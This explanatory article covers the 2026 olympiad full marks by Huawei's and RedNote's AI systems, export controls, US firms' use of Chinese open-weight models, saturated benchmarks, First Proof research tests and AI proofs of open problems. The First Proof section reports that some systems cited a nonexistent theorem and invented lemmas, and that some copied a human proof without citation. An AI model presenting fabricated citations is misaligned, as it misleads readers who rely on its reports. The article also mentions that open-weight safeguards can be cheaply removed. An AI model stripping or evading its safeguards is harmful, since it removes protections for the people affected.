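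If the agent did run on Ascend chips, the controls did not prevent Huawei from building a system that can solve a full olympiad paper. But running such a system takes fairly little hardware for a large company. NVIDIA's contest run used the equivalent of about 530 GB200 processors for nine hours. If one of Huawei's 384-chip clusters is roughly equal to 72 of those processors, as Forrester's comparison suggests, the same run would take seven or eight clusters, or about 2,800 Ascend chips. Huawei makes the chips and could probably set aside that many for two days.

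A chip shortage has a greater effect on work that needs far more chips, such as training very large models, running many experiments at once and serving millions of users. Richard Yu's explanation for the size of openPangu 2.0, which is probably the agent's base model, suggests that Huawei was short of chips. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, or how fast it can run them, and scaling01 points out that better chips increase both.

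The score can't show how much the export controls hindered Huawei either. With unlimited access to NVIDIA's processors, the company might have built a much stronger agent, but that agent could not have scored higher than 42, the maximum.

RedNote's result is even weaker evidence, because the company has not disclosed which chips trained its model. A Chinese model's success may depend on American hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The same newsletter cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions. Testing whether the export controls work would require knowing how much computing power Chinese laboratories have, where it came from and what they would have done with more.

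### Open weights and American customers

Chinese laboratories compete partly by giving their models away. In mid-July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai.

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that their average lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026 has been four months, or 8 points. (At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, so converting between points and months is rough.) For many customers, a much cheaper model that is a few months behind is the better choice.

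The price advantage depends on the task. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies that use Chinese AI models. Its examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) in The Record. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

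IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

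The companies' choices show that Chinese models are good enough and cheap enough for everyday tasks like these, which don't require olympiad mathematics.

The committees consider this dependence dangerous, and Huawei is one of their main examples. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee write that small American carriers kept buying Huawei's network equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The chairs argue that AI models are harder to remove, since a company can download one, adapt it and build it into other products under a new name.

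The comparison works better for how hard it is to switch than for how much control the supplier has. A Chinese company can't withdraw weights that a customer has already downloaded, and running them in the United States greatly reduces the risk that user data will reach China. But the terms for future models can change. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

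The report also disputes the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind. It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. That still implies a lag of about five months, close to scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3. The committees' stronger point is that anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

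In the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release about the investigation's findings from the House Select Committee on China, the committees argue that much of China's apparent progress comes from unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another company's outputs without permission. They also argue that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. If they are right, part of these developers' progress depends on American laboratories staying ahead.

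Huawei and RedNote have not published the training data for their olympiad systems, so outsiders can't check whether American models contributed to them. The American company NVIDIA trained its SFT model on examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model.

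## What full marks say about mathematical ability

A score of 42 is strong evidence that a system can solve olympiad problems as well as the best students. It is much weaker evidence about how the system compares with other AI systems or whether it could do mathematical research.

### Whether the systems beat the students

Seven students also scored 42, so Huawei's and RedNote's systems tied with them and outscored the other 659.

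A common objection is that an AI system can make hundreds of attempts and submit the best one, as NVIDIA's did. Emily Riehl added in Scientific American that students who pooled their work this way would probably score higher too.

The students' 2026 results give an idea of how much higher. Switzerland's team finished 38th, and its six members averaged about 20 points, which is bronze level. A single paper with the team's best solution to each problem would have scored at least 34, five points above the gold cutoff. (The real gain might be smaller, because the team would have to recognise its best solutions before anyone had marked them.)

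Terence Tao, himself an IMO gold medallist, thinks an AI system's ability can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help it gets during a test, and on how people report the results.

Several facts support the 2026 scores: the official rules banned human help, IMO graders marked the proofs, and NVIDIA's system had the same time as the students. It is less clear whether Huawei's and RedNote's systems had the same time.

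The systems also had to choose which proofs to submit without a marker's help, and picking a complete proof out of hundreds of drafts takes mathematical judgment. Students do something similar when they try several ideas on scratch paper and hand in one. Some models don't need the extra attempts. Claude Opus 5 wrote 24 solutions to the 2026 problems without tools, and all 24 passed.

The defence is valid for the result, because the systems solved the problems, apparently without help. It does not show that the contest was equal, since there is no agreed way to decide how many processors are equivalent to one student.

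### Why the contest can no longer rank AI systems

A test is saturated when many of the systems it is meant to compare get the maximum score. Besides Huawei's and RedNote's systems, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and AxiomProver scored 42 on the 2026 problems in unofficial tests. The contest still ranks students well, since their median score was 16.

Six problems are too few to distinguish between systems that rarely fail. Suppose one system solves 97% of olympiad problems and another solves 99.9%. The weaker one fails 30 times as often, but it would still score full marks, 42 points, on about 83% of papers, compared with 99% for the stronger one. An unusually hard paper might separate them, but the organisers choose problems to suit students.

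Testers have therefore moved to harder questions. Epoch AI's FrontierMath has 300, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to questions that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compared OpenAI's o4-mini with about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, who worked in eight teams and had 4.5 hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. o4-mini beat the teams' average score but not their combined score, another example of how much pooling attempts can help.

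The best score on FrontierMath was 2% until OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24%, and it reached 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in an October review of AI forecasts that models had reached 94% by September 2026. A computer checks only the final answers, so even this score does not show whether a model can write a complete proof.

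Open problems avoid some of these limits. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied and that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no internet access. In the first results, GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

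The fixed list also addresses a weakness of company announcements that Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". If a company announces ten solved problems, readers need to know whether it tried twenty or two thousand.

Even on this list, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month.

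### Ten unpublished research problems

Research is more uncertain than the olympiad, as well as harder. A researcher may not know whether a statement is true and may need years to find out, whereas a contestant knows that every problem has a solution a student can find within hours. Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, who arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal but was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

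The First Proof project tests AI directly on research problems. Its June 2026 round was, according to Nature, the first test to combine research-level problems that were absent from the training data with formal marking by mathematicians.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI systems on research mathematics. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research, each with a proof of at most eight pages that they had never made public. The organisers first tried the problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes each and kept only those that none of the models solved. They then ran four AI systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human input, so they had the prompts, costs and logs, which the olympiad's graders do not get.

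Thirty experts marked the solutions, with two or three reading each one. They did not know which system had written it. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions:

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA's harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
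| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with one prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Together the systems passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil passed six and probably would have passed a seventh without errors in OpenAI's service, and technical faults also affected Momus. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system six or seven out of ten, hence the grade in its headline.

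In one of the problems, a set of weights adds up to 1, and each weight is counted independently with probability p. The task is to find every p for which, whatever the weights are, the counted ones have at least probability p of adding up to p or more.

Some values of p are easy to rule out. With two weights of 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1, both weights have to count, which happens with probability p², less than p. Three weights of 1/3 rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. Below 1/3 the full answer is unknown, and the contributors' own proof covers only values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved the statement for p = 1/k, for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k with k ≥ 6. Its solution passed, and the second family appears to be new.

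ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness instead submitted proofs for the whole range up to 1/3. Both relied on two lemmas that are not in the papers they cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of UCLA's. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT cited a nonexistent theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. Olympiad solutions rarely depend on the research literature, so a high Olympiad score does not show whether a system cites that literature accurately.

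Three of the systems solved a problem about twisted strips by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem. Two of those solutions copied even his labels without citing the paper. But ProofCouncil's proof about a randomly disturbed heat equation used a new approach and established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did.

### Full marks at the olympiad, none in research

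First Proof ran another round in October, testing five systems on ten new problems. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. First Proof (2026) reported that a system built on Kimi K3 solved none, at a cost of about $2,000, and that every solution it submitted contained major errors.

Kimi K3 had scored 42 in Deedy Das's rerun of the 2026 olympiad, and had solved all six problems in Lean with HOA, a harness by Zhang and colleagues. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists Zhang as team leader for the October system, which used a harness called Humanize. Poor software is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure.

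This is the clearest evidence that full marks at the olympiad do not guarantee research ability. It covers only one system and ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra is newer than Kimi K3. But ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which is older than Kimi K3, had passed five problems from a different set in June. The reviewers judged the Kimi system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

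Neither round included a system from Huawei or RedNote, so it is unknown whether the two companies' olympiad systems would do as well on such problems as GPT-6 Astra or as badly as Kimi K3.

### AI proofs of open problems

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science:

| Date | Result | Whose AI |
|---|---|---|
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI |
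| 6 October | 372 results, including the Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| 24 November | Exact exponent of matrix multiplication | OpenAI |

An internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This was only the second solution of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

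OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems for the October release, so the 372 results represent a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Of the 372 results, 42% came with complete Lean certificates. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation.

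The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method always achieves at least about 88% of the maximum number of links. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for doing so would give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems.

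OpenAI's proof has a Lean certificate but is very hard to read. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years and found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", although its central construction was completely new. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three other researchers had hurried to publish a milestone result of their own before the AI proof appeared.

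The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that certain zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models. The Lean proof has 17.4 million lines, about 27,000 times as many as AxiomProver's proof of Problem A1 from the 2025 Putnam. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof's steps the next day with several proof checkers.

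Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which compares two formulas for square tables of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is quick to calculate even for large tables. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the two proofs, which show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

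The next day, OpenAI proved that the work needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^(9/4), according to *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026). The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means a billion steps instead of a trillion.

Some critics doubt that such results advance mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. The Riemann proof does not yet do this. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

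The criticism is about what mathematicians want from a proof, not whether the hypothesis is true. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use them without that assumption. But in August, Tao (2026) had warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that no human might be able to explain a verified proof of a major result. He argues that a solution fully contributes to mathematics only when other people have understood it and built it into the theory of their field. Olympiad proofs are much easier for other people to understand. Two medallists could read RedNote's solution to Problem 3 and comment on its idea within days.

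All the proofs in the table came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and neither Huawei nor RedNote appears to have announced anything comparable. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027. An outside team could build an entry on RedNote's dots3-note Preview, but not on the private branch that scored 42.
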